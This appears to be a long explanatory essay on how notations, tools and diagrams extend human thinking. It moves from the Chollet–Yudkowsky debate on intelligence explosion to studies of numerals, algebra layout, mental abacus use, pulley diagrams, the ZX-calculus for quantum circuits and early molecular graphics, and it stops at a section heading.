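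But an AI could use the same tools, including research papers and design software, so people wouldn't necessarily keep up with it just because they owe most of their success to tools. The size of the gap would depend largely on how tools and minds combine. Suppose a person contributes 1 unit of ability, an AI contributes 10, and their shared tools contribute 99. If the contributions add up, the person reaches 100 and the AI 109, a small difference. If they multiply, the person reaches 99 and the AI 990.

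One of the people Vinding is answering says that tools amplify what an agent can gain by being more intelligent than its competitors. Vinding replies that better technology also strengthens everyone else, gives an AI more to master before it could take over, and helps society learn more about the risks. This is a reasonable point about power, which depends on what others can do, but it doesn't show how much more an AI could get out of the same tools than its competitors could. That probably varies from tool to tool. A speed card gives a brilliant pilot and an average one the same number, whereas a good programmer gets much more from a compiler than a poor one does.

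People have taken part in every round of chip design at Intel, so the pace so far includes the time they needed to think, meet and learn. This means we also can't tell from Intel's history how fast the cycle would go if an AI did those parts.

### Whether civilization does most of the thinking

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that most human intelligence is outside human heads. The idea he was attacking is that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until AI was far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the institute where he wrote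 his 2002 paper.)

Chollet writes that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", by which he means civilization. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known a few thousand words and no writing, and exceptionally intelligent people today don't gain exceptional power over their circumstances. He concludes that people are limited more by their environment than by their brains. He argues that the ability to design AI lies mainly in shared tools such as books, mathematics and computers, which have been improving for a long time. A better brain would improve only one part of this system, and other parts would soon become the bottleneck.

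He also cites children who grew up outside human culture and never developed human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that the visual cortex doesn't develop properly without light either, but this doesn't mean the environment contains the ability to see. Light was always present as the visual cortex evolved, so there was no selection pressure for one that could develop without it. A brain can likewise depend on culture to develop and still do much of the thinking itself.

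Yudkowsky answers Chollet's claim about tools by saying that an AI could have a "continuous, high-bandwidth interaction with its own onboard cognitive tools". This applies the earlier argument from integration to a whole civilization. He supports it with a chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who were led by four chess masters and coordinated in an online forum. Yudkowsky thinks thousands of people achieved so little together because they can exchange ideas only through slow speech.

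A single game is weak evidence for this, because most of the opposing players were presumably much weaker, and adding more of them might not have helped however well they communicated. People can also work together with very few words when someone has designed their jobs and instruments to fit together, as in the cockpit. Yudkowsky may still be right about problems for which nobody has worked out such a division of labor.

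His better example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. Strong human players learn from records of past games and from masters who teach them as children, so much of their skill comes from knowledge that earlier players built up. AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge, and after three days of playing against itself it was far stronger than any person. It still depended on chips and designers that civilization had produced, and Go is unusually convenient because a computer can simulate it exactly and quickly. A program that was learning chemistry would sometimes have to wait for a real experiment. But AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim that no single system can quickly surpass what people have built up together.

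Chollet's boldest statement is that human brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had only today's computers. He guesses that progress might speed up by only a factor of 50, since they would have to wait for their experiments, but that is still a great deal. A simple formula shows what this guess requires. If thinking takes up a share *f* of the time that research takes now, and everything else goes on at the old speed, then

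speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/1000).

Research goes about 48 times as fast when thinking takes 98% of the time, but only 5 times as fast when it takes 80%. Yudkowsky expects that the researchers would choose smaller experiments to wait less, which would help, but neither he nor Chollet measures how researchers spend their time.

Similar arithmetic limits the value of a built-in representation. If a chemist spends a tenth of her working time operating modelling software and reading its output, a module that eliminated this would let her get about 11% more done in the same time (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). A larger benefit would have to come from ideas she would get from the module but not from the software, or from work she now avoids because the software makes it too slow.

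### Following any reasoning, only more slowly

In *On human intelligence… a perspective from computer science*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire makes an even more general argument from the theory of computation. He starts from the principle that computers are all equivalent except in speed and memory. Given enough of both, any general-purpose computer can run whatever another can, by imitating it step by step if necessary. Lemire doubts that any person's brain runs twice as fast as another's, and people can extend their memories with pen and paper or a search engine, which at worst slows them down. He concludes that if one person can do an intellectual task, most others can too, though they may need more time and more tools.

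Lemire compares people with one another, but the physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion about machines. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind could understand. In his view, an AI could surpass them only in speed and memory, both of which people can increase with technology. If he is right, people could in principle understand any program that an AI with a codic cortex could.

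A person with enough paper can carry out every step of a program that someone else has written, but Lemire's principle doesn't explain where the program comes from. Larkin and Simon's geometry example, in which the drawing brought to mind a theorem that the words did not, is about this earlier stage of finding the reasoning. Carrying out the steps also doesn't guarantee understanding, since a clerk could work through a long calculation correctly without knowing what it was for. Deutsch claims that people can also understand the result, but that is a separate claim about minds, which doesn't follow from the equivalence of computers.

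"Only more slowly" can also mean a huge difference in speed. An ordinary processor carries out a billion or more simple steps each second. Someone who did one step every ten seconds on paper, without stopping to sleep, would take about 317 years to do a billion. In practice the person would run the program on a computer and get the answer in a second, but would then have read the result without following the reasoning the computer carried out.

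Lemire expects better tools to make differences between people less important. A scholar with a gigantic memory had a great advantage in 1900, but Lemire thinks such a scholar will eventually lose to someone who relies more on computers, as chess players did. This is plausible when people compete with each other, but less comforting when they compete with an AI. The difference between two scholars shrinks because the computer does more of the work for both, and an AI can use that computer too.

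Speed also affects which problems people take on. Suppose an AI with the right built-in representation solves a problem in 100 hours. A person who needs 50 times as long will take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, which an important problem may well justify. A person who needs 1,000 times as long will take 100,000 hours, but a working life of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year has only 80,000. A team could finish sooner if the work divides neatly. If it doesn't, successors would have to take over, and as Yudkowsky points out in his answer to Chollet, each new person has to learn everything from scratch, whereas software can be copied. Researchers choose problems they expect to finish, so most would never start on this one, even if they could have followed every step.

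## What numerals and algebra do for the mind

People and many animals can judge quantities without notation. In *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*, De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm describe neurons in monkeys' brains that respond most strongly to a particular number of items, such as two, and more weakly to numbers further from it. But this built-in sense gives only estimates. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues trained Russian-English bilinguals to add two-digit numbers in one of their languages. Afterwards the bilinguals found exact answers much faster in that language than in the other, but estimated equally fast in both. Dehaene's group concluded that people store exact sums in the language they learn them in, but that their sense of rough quantity doesn't depend on language.

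Nobody is born with a module that can multiply 735 by 278, yet most people who have been to school can do it with a pencil. Written numerals may substitute for the missing module, or they may only break the task into pieces that eyes, hands and memorized facts can manage, as speed bugs do for pilots. In the second case, those ordinary abilities still limit what people can do with a notation, and a mind with the module built in might still have an advantage.

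### Multiplying 735 by 278

To multiply 735 by 278 on paper, a person multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which makes nine small products:

| | 7 (hundreds) | 3 (tens) | 5 (ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8 (ones)** | 56 hundreds | 24 tens | 40 ones |
| **7 (tens)** | 49 thousands | 21 hundreds | 35 tens |
| **2 (hundreds)** | 14 ten-thousands | 6 thousands | 10 hundreds |

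Adding the entries with the same place value gives 40 ones, 59 tens, 87 hundreds, 55 thousands and 14 ten-thousands, which total 204,330. The usual school layout adds the products row by row, as 5,880 + 51,450 + 147,000, but it uses the same nine products.

The person never has to remember anything harder than 7 × 8 = 56. The columns keep track of the powers of ten. Suppose *a* is a digit *i* places from the right-hand end of one number, counting the last digit as place 0, and *b* is a digit *j* places from the end of the other. Their product adds

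*a* × *b* × 10^(*i* + *j*)

to the answer. The 3 in 735 and the 7 in 278 are both in place 1, so they add 3 × 7 × 10², or 2,100. On paper, the person only has to recall that three sevens are 21 and write the 21 so that it ends in the hundreds column. The paper also holds 5,880 while the person works out 51,450, which would be hard to do mentally.

In *The Integration of Internal and External Information in Numerical Tasks*, Zhang and Wang compare this with the same problem in Roman numerals, DCCXXXV × CCLXXVIII. The numerals have seven and nine symbols, so multiplying every symbol in one by every symbol in the other takes 63 products. Many of these repeat, and grouping them leaves only 20 different ones. For example, X × X = C comes up six times and gives DC, or 600. But the answer contains 204 thousands, so writing it compactly takes symbols larger than M.

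### What the page shows and what the reader remembers

In *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* (1993), Zhang and Norman worked out which parts of a written calculation a person can see on the page and which have to come from memory. They developed the analysis further in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995).

Number notations differ in how many dimensions they use. A pile of stones has one dimension, the quantity of stones. Arabic numerals have two, because each digit gives the number of units and its position gives the size of those units. In 447, the middle 4 stands for four tens. Roman numerals have a third dimension, because they also group by fives. Using more than one dimension makes numerals far shorter. Representing 735,000 takes a thousand times as many stones as representing 735, but only three more digits.

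Zhang and Norman then look at whether quantity, position or shape represents each dimension. Quantity and position are visible, so a reader can see that three strokes are more than two. Shapes are different, because nothing about the shape of a 7 makes it look larger than a 3, and the reader has to remember that it is. These choices divide the work between page and memory differently in each system:

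| System | How many units | Size of each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian numerals | Seen, as repeated symbols | Remembered, from the symbol's shape |
| Greek letter numerals | Remembered, from the letter | Remembered, from the same letter |
| Arabic numerals | Remembered, from the digit's shape | Seen, from the digit's position |
| Japanese abacus | Seen, from the number and position of beads | Seen, from the bead's column |

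A larger base means more arithmetic facts to memorize. Base 10 has nine nonzero digits, so there are 45 products to learn, counting 3 × 7 and 7 × 3 as one. The Babylonians used base 60, and a separate symbol for each number up to 59 would have meant 1,770 products. They avoided this by building their digits out of marks for ten and one, but writing 57 then took 12 marks. The choice of symbols, the last part of Zhang and Norman's analysis, mainly affects how easily people can read and write the numerals.

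They divide the multiplication of two digits into five steps. For the 3 in 735 and the 7 in 278, a person has to:

1. find the power of ten for each digit (1 and 1);
2. add the powers (2);
3. find the value of each digit (3 and 7);
4. multiply the values (21);
5. attach the power to the result (21 hundreds).

With Arabic numerals, the information for steps 1, 2 and 5 is on the page, while steps 3 and 4 depend on memory. Greek numerals used a different letter for each number of ones, tens and hundreds, so 30 was λ and 70 was ο. Neither letter shows that it stands for a number of tens, so people have to do all five steps in their heads. Zhang and Norman conclude that Arabic numerals are more efficient for multiplication.

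Their analysis shows where the information is, but not how long people take to use it. De Cruz and colleagues mention that the historian Paul Tannery practiced calculating with Greek numerals in the 1880s and found it took little longer than with modern ones. One man's report without timings isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that practice can make remembered steps almost as quick as visible ones.

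Zhang and Wang measured how quickly 32 students could pick the larger of two two-digit numbers shown together on a screen. If people convert each numeral into a single quantity, their speed should depend only on how far apart the quantities are. Earlier experiments had found this pattern when people compared a number on a screen with one held in memory. But when one number was 65, Zhang and Wang's students responded more slowly to 36–39 than to 41–44, even though 36–39 is further from 65. The likely reason is that the final digits 6 to 9 are larger than the 5 in 65, which points to the wrong answer. The reversal didn't appear when students compared numbers with 55, so the evidence is mixed. Still, it suggests that people often work directly with the digits they see instead of using a built-in sense of quantity to compare whole numbers.

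### Whether place value is better

*Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (Schlimm and Neth, 2008) compares addition and multiplication on paper using place value and using Roman numerals, a sign-value system in which each symbol keeps its value wherever it appears. Schlimm and Neth modeled both systems and counted how often a person would have to read a symbol, shift attention, recall a fact, hold an intermediate result in memory or write something down. They concluded that the systems are computationally similar as well as informationally equivalent, which contradicts the view of many historians and psychologists that place value is plainly superior.

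Adding 735 and 278 shows how this could be true. With Arabic numerals, a person recalls 5 + 8, 3 + 7 and 7 + 2 and carries twice to reach 1,013. With Roman numerals, the person gathers all 16 symbols into D CCCC L XXXXX VV III and then simplifies. Two V's become an X, five X's an L, two L's a C, five C's a D, and two D's an M, which leaves MXIII. This takes more looking and writing but no memorized sums. Roman multiplication also relies on simple facts, because every symbol stands for 1 or 5 times a power of ten. The only product that isn't obvious is 5 × 5 = 25, although the person still has to keep track of the powers of ten.

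Schlimm and Neth found that the standard Arabic methods reduce work on the page by relying more on memory, while their Roman methods do the opposite. Arabic numerals save writing partly because schoolchildren spend years memorizing tables, so the argument for them can't be that they move more of the work onto the page.

Roman numerals are longer than decimal numerals on average, but the average ratio doesn't increase as the numbers grow. Without later forms such as IV, they use an average of 2.5 symbols for each decimal digit. If the system keeps gaining symbols for larger units, multiplying two numbers therefore takes about 6¼ times as many symbol products as digit products, whether the numbers have three digits or thirty. By Simon's looser standard, which allows one representation to be slower as long as the ratio stays fixed, the two systems are computationally equivalent for multiplication.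 Tally marks would fail this standard badly, since just writing 204,330 would take 204,330 strokes.

The models describe the steps a person would have to take, rather than records of how people calculated. Schlimm and Neth devised the Roman methods themselves, and historians have no direct evidence of how Romans used their numerals to calculate. Whether the two systems are similar in the models also depends on how many glances at the page equal one act of remembering, and only experiments with people can settle that number.

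Experiments on learning have favored sign-value systems. In *The Role of Number Notation*, Krajcsi and Szabó (2012) taught people the rules of two artificial number systems. Participants compared and added numbers more easily in the sign-value system.

Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Learning Number Notations*, tested whether people could work out the rules of a number notation for themselves. They built two base-three systems from the same three unfamiliar symbols. With letters in place of the symbols, the sign-value system uses A for 1, B for 3 and C for 9, so seven is BBA. The place-value system has digits for 1, 2 and 3 but no zero, so seven is 21, meaning two threes and a one. Half of the 204 participants saw each system, watching its first twelve numbers appear in order 60 times. They knew that each expression stood for a quantity but not which one. They then chose the larger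 of two numbers in 528 trials, half of which used twelve numbers they had never seen. Another 102 people learned a list of similar expressions in an arbitrary order.

| Group | Correct on numbers from training | Correct on new numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-value | 89% | 85% |
| Place-value | 81% | 76% |
| Arbitrary order | 53% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people in the first two groups had learned much more than a list. The sign-value group did better on both familiar and new numbers, although its members took about a tenth of a second longer on the familiar ones and may have traded some speed for accuracy. The new numbers were a harder test for the place-value group. All twelve training numbers in that system have one or two digits, while the next twelve all have three, so participants had to guess what a third position meant. The sign-value group had already seen all three of its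 symbols. However, the harder test can't explain the difference on familiar numbers.

Weiers and colleagues didn't test arithmetic, and nobody seems to have trained people equally well in both kinds of system and then compared how they multiply. The remaining case for place value is that it keeps numerals short, lets ten symbols represent any whole number, and makes the power of ten visible. It doesn't seem easier to learn, and columns and carrying are the main obstacles for children learning to calculate with it. The notation most people now use for calculation takes years of training, whereas one might expect the best notation to feel the most natural if numerals worked by activating a module for number.

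### Algebra in words and in symbols

Algebra can help people work out what to calculate, while numerals help those who already know. In the ninth century, the Baghdad mathematician al-Khwarizmi solved the problem "a square and ten roots equal thirty-nine" entirely in words. The root is the unknown number, and the square is that number times itself. His rule is to halve the number of roots, which gives 5, and square that to get 25. Adding 25 to 39 gives 64, whose square root is 8. Subtracting the 5 from 8 leaves the answer, 3. This is correct because the square is 9 and ten roots are 30, which add up to 39.

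The verbal rule doesn't explain why anyone would halve the number of roots, so al-Khwarizmi proved it separately with a drawing. In modern notation the solution is:

*x*² + 10*x* = 39

*x*² + 10*x* + 25 = 64

(*x* + 5)² = 64

*x* + 5 = 8 or *x* + 5 = −8

*x* = 3 or *x* = −13

A reader can check each line by comparing it with the one before. Someone who knows that (*x* + 5)² multiplies out to *x*² + 10*x* + 25 can also see why adding 25 helps. The notation also leads to −13, which al-Khwarizmi left out because he accepted only positive answers.

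Algebra can also bring apparently different problems together. Al-Khwarizmi needed another rule for "three roots and four equal a square", in which the last step is to add half the number of roots instead of subtracting it. With letters for the known numbers and negative numbers allowed, both problems have the form *x*² + *bx* = *c*, and a single line solves them:

(*x* + *b*/2)² = *c* + *b*²/4

For the second problem, *b* is −3 and *c* is 4, so *x* is 4 or −1.

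The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that symbols let people go "almost mechanically by the eye" through steps in reasoning that would otherwise need harder thought, and that a good notation frees the mind for more advanced problems. Algebra fits this account well, since somebody who knows the rules can rearrange an equation without thinking about what *x* means.

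Kenneth Iverson, who designed the programming language APL, argued in his 1979 Turing Award lecture, "Notation as a Tool of Thought", that a good notation should also be suggestive, so that an expression for one problem brings to mind expressions for others. In APL, +/⍳5 adds the whole numbers from 1 to 5 and gives 15. Replacing the plus sign with a multiplication sign gives their product, 120. A person who has written the first expression may well wonder about the second. The notation thus influences ideas in a small way, as a built-in module might, but only for someone already using it. A computer can also run APL expressions, unlike algebra written on paper.

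### Seeing the order of operations

Whitehead's remark about the eye turned out to be nearly literally true. The traditional view in psychology is that people translate an equation into abstract mental symbols and then apply rules to them, so unimportant details of how the equation is printed should not affect their reasoning. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, tested this by asking people whether equations were valid while varying the layout in ways that made no mathematical difference.

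One equation of the kind they gave to college students appears in *A perceptual account of symbolic reasoning*:

*a* + *b* ∗ *c* + *d* = *c* + *d* ∗ *a* + *b*

The equation *a* + *b* × *c* + *d* = *c* + *d* × *a* + *b* isn't valid in general, because multiplication comes before addition. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left side is 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 and the right side is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Someone who did the additions first would get 3 × 7 on the left and 7 × 3 on the right, and would wrongly accept the equation. Printing *a*+*b* and *c*+*d* close together, with wide gaps around the multiplication signs, encourages this mistake.

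In all four of Landy and Goldstone's experiments, people were most accurate when the visual grouping matched the mathematical grouping. The benefit was larger when the right answer depended on the order of operations. In a later experiment, 201 adults each worked out 200 expressions that mixed addition with multiplication. They were faster and more accurate when the spacing matched the order of operations, and they did operations in the wrong order more often when the spacing was misleading. These people knew that multiplication comes before addition, so the spacing would not have caused these errors if their reasoning had been purely abstract.

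Ordinary notation already makes use of this tendency. The sum of *p* and *q* needs a plus sign, but their product is written *pq*, with no gap. Typesetting programs put more space around a plus sign than around a multiplication sign, and people seem to do the same when writing equations by hand. Readers can therefore see the order of operations in the layout without having to recall it, as long as the spacing isn't altered.

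Vision groups nearby things together whatever they are, and *Bringing Back the Balance* offers this principle as an explanation for the spacing effects. On that account, people see *a*+*b* as a unit for the same reason that they see two nearby dots as a pair, and they don't need a special faculty for equations to make these errors. People doing algebra use a module they already have, and some of its tendencies cause mistakes.

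However, practice may change what people see. People usually compare two features more accurately when both belong to the same visual object than when they belong to different ones. *Mastering algebra retrains the visual system to perceive hierarchical structure in equations* (2016) reports the same advantage for symbols within one part of an algebraic expression, such as the *b* and *c* in *a* + *b* ∗ *c* + *d*. Only people who had mastered the order of operations showed this advantage, and those who showed it more strongly were better at judging whether equations were valid.

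This looks like a step toward a built-in representation, because skilled people seem to see a product as a unit without having to work it out. But comparing people with different levels of skill doesn't show that learning algebra caused the difference, since people who readily see groups may find algebra easier. Seeing *bc* as a unit is also very different from seeing that adding 25 to *x*² + 10*x* would make it a square, which requires knowing a particular pattern.

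### An abacus in the head

The evidence that people can internalize a notation is better for arithmetic. Neth asked people to add up lists of single digits in their heads and timed each addition. They did 16 + 4 faster than 16 + 3, even though 4 is larger, and 16 + 5 took longer than either. The fastest of the four was 20 + 6, since it only means replacing the zero. The boundary at twenty comes from counting in tens, not from the numbers themselves, and it affects people's mental arithmetic even when they have no paper.

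Some people calculate on an imaginary abacus. On the Japanese abacus, each column has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. To show 735, the user sets the five-bead and two one-beads in the hundreds column, three one-beads in the tens column, and the five-bead in the ones column. The user can see both the value of each digit and its power of ten, so there are fewer facts to memorize than with written numerals. After enough practice, many users put the abacus away and picture the beads moving, and experts often prefer this to handling real beads.

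In "Representing exact number visually using mental abacus" (2012), the psychologists Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who had learned this technique. They concluded that the children held the imaginary abacus in visual memory as a set of separate columns. The children could manage only about three or four columns reliably, close to the number of objects people can usually keep in visual memory at once. A distracting verbal task interfered relatively little with practiced users' calculations, and more with those of untrained people. This suggests that mental abacus users held exact numbers largely as pictures instead of words.

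A brain-scanning study that De Cruz and colleagues describe is consistent with this but less direct. During arithmetic, native English speakers showed more activity in language areas, while native Chinese speakers showed more in areas for planning movements. The researchers suggested this was because the Chinese speakers had learned arithmetic with an abacus at school. But the two groups differed in many other ways, so schooling is only one possible explanation.

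In 2016, Barner, Frank and colleagues published a follow-up, a three-year randomized trial of 204 children who were five to seven years old at the start. Children who learned the mental abacus became better at arithmetic than the control group, so ordinary classes can teach the skill. But the training didn't improve their working memory or other basic mental abilities. Children who started with better spatial memory gained the most.

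People can move an external representation into their heads and then work without the physical one, which is encouraging for the dispute about AI. The discouraging part is that an imaginary abacus has to fit into a visual memory that evolved for other purposes, while a real abacus can have as many columns as its maker likes. The answer to 735 × 278 already needs six. An AI's designers could give it a larger working memory along with the new representation, but abacus training doesn't seem to enlarge a child's working memory.

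### Testing whether notation builds a module

Practice gives people some small modules, in the broad sense that doesn't require modules to be innate. An educated adult can read 4,711 or recall that 7 × 8 is 56 almost instantly and with little effort. Multiplying 735 by 278 consists largely of steps like these, but a person still has to carry them out in order and pay attention throughout. This helps explain why paper arithmetic works well for short numbers and poorly for long ones. If a person calculates and places each digit product correctly 99% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is about 91% for two three-digit numbers but 37% for two ten-digit ones. Checking can catch the errors, but it takes more time.

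In algebra, it is less clear whether practice does more than speed up the small steps. Researchers could test this by inventing a notation for an unfamiliar kind of problem and randomly assigning a few hundred adults to learn either the notation or the same rules in words. Both groups would practice for the same number of hours over several months, then solve larger and larger problems, some with a shortcut that nobody had mentioned. They would solve some problems with paper and some without, some while doing a distracting task, and some with misleading spacing.

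If learning the notation had built something like a module, the people who learned it would notice the shortcuts without looking for them, even without paper, while distracted, and in problems much larger than those they had practiced on. If they were only using their eyes and memories more cleverly, they would do well with a neatly written page but lose most of their advantage when the experimenters took the page away or changed the spacing.

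## How diagrams and molecular modelling software make problems visible

Diagrams make much more use of vision than column addition does, where people use it mainly to keep the digits in place. People can tell at a glance where things are, whether they touch and which ones connect, so an unfamiliar subject may become far easier if someone can draw its facts as positions, connections and shapes. But some facts are hard to draw, and viewers may not notice what a picture leaves out.

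### A pulley problem in words and in a picture

Larkin and Simon worked out how much effort a diagram saves on one elementary physics problem. A weight of 1 unit hangs from the left end of a rope that runs over pulley A. The right end of this rope helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, down under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C also helps hold up the second weight. If nothing moves, how heavy is the second weight?

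Everyone whom Larkin and Simon watched reached for a pencil and sketched the pulleys. The physics itself is simple, because an ideal rope pulls equally hard everywhere along its length and the forces on an object at rest balance. The solution takes seven steps:

1. Only one rope holds the first weight, so the left side of that rope carries 1.
2. The right side of the same rope also carries 1.
3. Pulley A has a pull of 1 on each side, so the rope holding it up carries 2.
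4. That rope still carries 2 after it passes over pulley B.
5. It carries 2 on the far side of pulley C as well.
6. Pulley C has 2 pulling up on each side, so it lifts with 4.
7. The first rope holds the second weight with 1 and pulley C with 4, so it weighs 5.

Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of 25 short statements, such as one saying that the second weight hangs from a certain rope. They then modeled a reasoner that reads through the list in order, starting from the last place where it found something useful. At each step it has to find the statements about the right rope or pulley. Twice it also has to read the whole list to make sure that no other rope is holding a weight. In total, it looks at 138 items.

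In the diagram version, the model stores the same facts by location. When it attends to a rope, it gets all the facts stored there at once. From there it can move only to a neighboring place, and there are never more than two. This removes almost all of the searching. The model may sometimes apply a rule too early, such as adding up the pulls on the second weight before all of them have been calculated, but these attempts fail immediately. It also doesn't need names for the ropes, because each rope's position identifies it.

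Both versions require the same seven steps of physics, so the diagram saves only the search. This saving grows with the size of the problem. A system with ten times as many pulleys would take about ten times as many steps, and a reasoner using the list would have to search a list ten times as long at each step. That reasoner would look at about a hundred times as many items, while one using the diagram would do only about ten times as much work.

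Larkin and Simon got these counts from a model that follows a fixed reading rule; they did not time people. A computer could avoid most of the search without a picture by indexing every statement that mentions each rope, and the diagram serves as an index that people can use by sight.

Larkin and Simon thought diagrams help even more with recognition. For example, when someone draws a line across two parallel lines, they can see eight angles that the text of the problem doesn't mention. In a longer geometry problem, Larkin and Simon found that most of the work of using the text alone was working out shapes like these.

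Economists use diagrams for subjects that have no shape. In a graph of supply and demand, a falling line shows how much people would buy at each price and a rising line shows how much producers would sell. The market price is where the lines cross. A tax of $10 on each item raises the supply line by $10. The viewer can see that the crossing point moves left and rises by less than $10, so people buy less and the price rises by less than the tax. If demand is *q* = 100 − *p* and supply is *q* = *p*, algebra shows that the price rises from $50 to $55 and sales fall from 50 to 45. The diagram shows the same pattern for any pair of lines that slope in these directions, though it doesn't give the exact amounts.

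### When a diagram does not help

A diagram helps only if it groups the facts that people need to use together. Physics teachers, for example, tell students to draw a separate diagram for each object, showing all the forces on that object and no others. For an engine pulling two cars, this gives one diagram and one equation for each car. Larkin and Simon say novices often put a force that acts on one car into the diagram for the other. The resulting diagrams look much like an expert's but lead to the wrong equations.

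The features that are easy to see in a diagram also have to be relevant to the problem. The London Underground map shows lines and connections correctly but not distances. People judge distances from it anyway, whatever its designer intended, so a visitor may take a train between two stations that are a few minutes' walk apart. A drawing of a triangle can mislead in a similar way, because it always shows one particular triangle, and a student may rely on a property that not all triangles share.

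Cheng (2002) cites experiments in which changing a problem's representation, but not its logical structure, made it more than ten times as hard. Someone new to a subject may not be able to tell when a bad representation is making a problem harder.

### Drawing quantum circuits

Quantum computing is a hard test for diagrams because quantum processes don't resemble anything in everyday life. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Physicists usually describe an operation on qubits with a matrix, a grid of numbers that doubles in height and width with each added qubit. The matrix for three qubits has 64 entries, and the one for ten has over a million.

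In 2008, the computer scientists Bob Coecke and Ross Duncan introduced an alternative called the ZX-calculus. It represents operations as networks of green and red dots called spiders, joined by lines called legs. The main rule is spider fusion. If a leg joins two spiders of the same color, they merge into one spider that keeps their other legs. Spiders can also carry angles, which add up when they merge, so green spiders marked 30° and 60° become one green spider marked 90°. Under another rule, if a green and a red spider share two legs, both of those legs disappear.

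These two rules are enough to simplify a small quantum circuit. A CNOT gate flips one qubit if another qubit is 1. In the ZX-calculus, it is a green spider on the controlling qubit's wire, joined by a leg to a red spider on the other wire. Suppose a circuit applies a CNOT from qubit 1 to qubit 2, then one from qubit 1 to qubit 3, then another from qubit 1 to qubit 2. The three green spiders on the first wire merge into one, and the two red spiders on the second wire also merge. Two legs now connect the green spider to this red one. Those legs disappear, and the red spider, with only two ends left, becomes a plain wire. This leaves a single CNOT from qubit 1 to qubit 3.

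In *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics*, Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues (2025) reduce three CNOT gates to one in the same way. To check the result without diagrams, a person would have to multiply 8 × 8 matrices, which is tedious and error-prone. The notation suits human vision because double connections and adjacent spiders of the same color are easy to see. It is also useful to computers, and researchers use programs that apply its rules to shorten much larger circuits.

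Mathematicians have also proved that the calculus is complete for qubits, which means that if two diagrams stand for the same matrix, the rules can always turn one into the other. Eight rules are enough. The conversion may still take many steps, and a person looking at a diagram of several hundred spiders can see dozens of legal moves and may have no idea which will help.

### The course for secondary-school pupils

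*Making the quantum world accessible to young learners through Quantum Picturalism* (Dündar-Coecke, Puca and colleagues, 2025) describes how Coecke and his colleagues taught the ZX-calculus to British pupils aged 16 to 18 in the summer of 2023. They received 734 applications in three weeks. From the applicants who said they could attend, they chose 75 at random, subject to fluent English, two free hours a week and a balance of boys and girls. Others replaced some pupils who dropped out, and 54 finished.

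The course lasted eight weeks, with recorded lectures and a one-hour online tutorial each week. The pupils then had three weeks to do an exam at home, using a sheet listing the rules. Apart from one easy two-part question, the exam questions were adapted from an Oxford postgraduate course. For one of these, pupils had to prove that a three-qubit circuit does nothing.

Coecke and colleagues report that 82% of the pupils passed and 48% earned a distinction, but these figures exclude pupils who failed the easy question, which checked that they had read the material. Of all 54 pupils, 36 (67%) scored 50 or more and 20 (37%) scored over 70. Dündar-Coecke and colleagues say that failing the easy question meant failing the exam, so at most 67% of the whole group passed. That is still impressive for teenagers who mostly had little or no prior knowledge of the subject.

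It is harder to say how much of this was due to the pictures, because the study had no comparison group and no exam at the start. The pupils were volunteers, and nobody supervised them during the three weeks of the exam. Coecke and Kissinger, who helped develop the notation, marked the scripts, and Coecke gave higher marks on average. The funding came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that uses the notation and employed many of the researchers.

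*Kindergarden quantum mechanics graduates* (2021) had proposed a more demanding study, in which pupils and Oxford postgraduates would do the same tasks. It also mentioned an older suggestion that pupils using pictures could outperform their own teachers using matrices. The 2023 study made neither comparison. Teaching another group of pupils the same rules with written lists of which spiders connect to which could have shown whether vision was responsible. If those pupils had done much worse, that would be good evidence that seeing the connections mattered.

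The course also omitted the Schrödinger equation, which describes how a quantum system changes continuously over time, and covered little about algorithms. When asked which tutorials they had understood best, 50 of the 54 pupils named the one introducing spiders, but only 13 named the one on advanced teleportation (a way of transferring a quantum state between distant places). One pupil wanted more on how the system connects to physics. This suggests that the pupils found the moves easier to learn than their uses.

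### From plastic models to the screen

Molecules seem better suited to vision than quantum circuits because they have actual shapes. Before chemists had computer graphics, they built models from balls, rods and wire. These models represent some rules of chemistry physically, as the pole represents a rule in the Tower of Hanoi. Two solid plastic atoms can't occupy the same space, so anyone handling the model obeys that rule without thinking about it. But a protein has thousands of atoms, and a physical model of a protein takes a long time to build and even longer to change.

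In the mid-1960s, the biologist Cyrus Levinthal and his colleagues at MIT built an interactive computer display of molecules. History of Information's *Cyrus Levinthal Builds the First System for Interactive Display of Molecular Structures* dates the system to 1966, while Langridge's *Interactive three-dimensional computer graphics in molecular biology* dates the first use of such graphics on large biological molecules to 1964. The screen was an oscilloscope that drew a molecule's bonds as glowing lines. Users could alter a structure while the program calculated how nearby atoms affected one another.

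The display at MIT was the only one of its kind, and other laboratories took years to get anything comparable. Even in 1976, the laboratory that Langridge founded, now called UCSF RBVI, paid about $500,000 for a graphics system and the computer to run it. A chemist can now do much more on an ordinary laptop.

### What the software calculates

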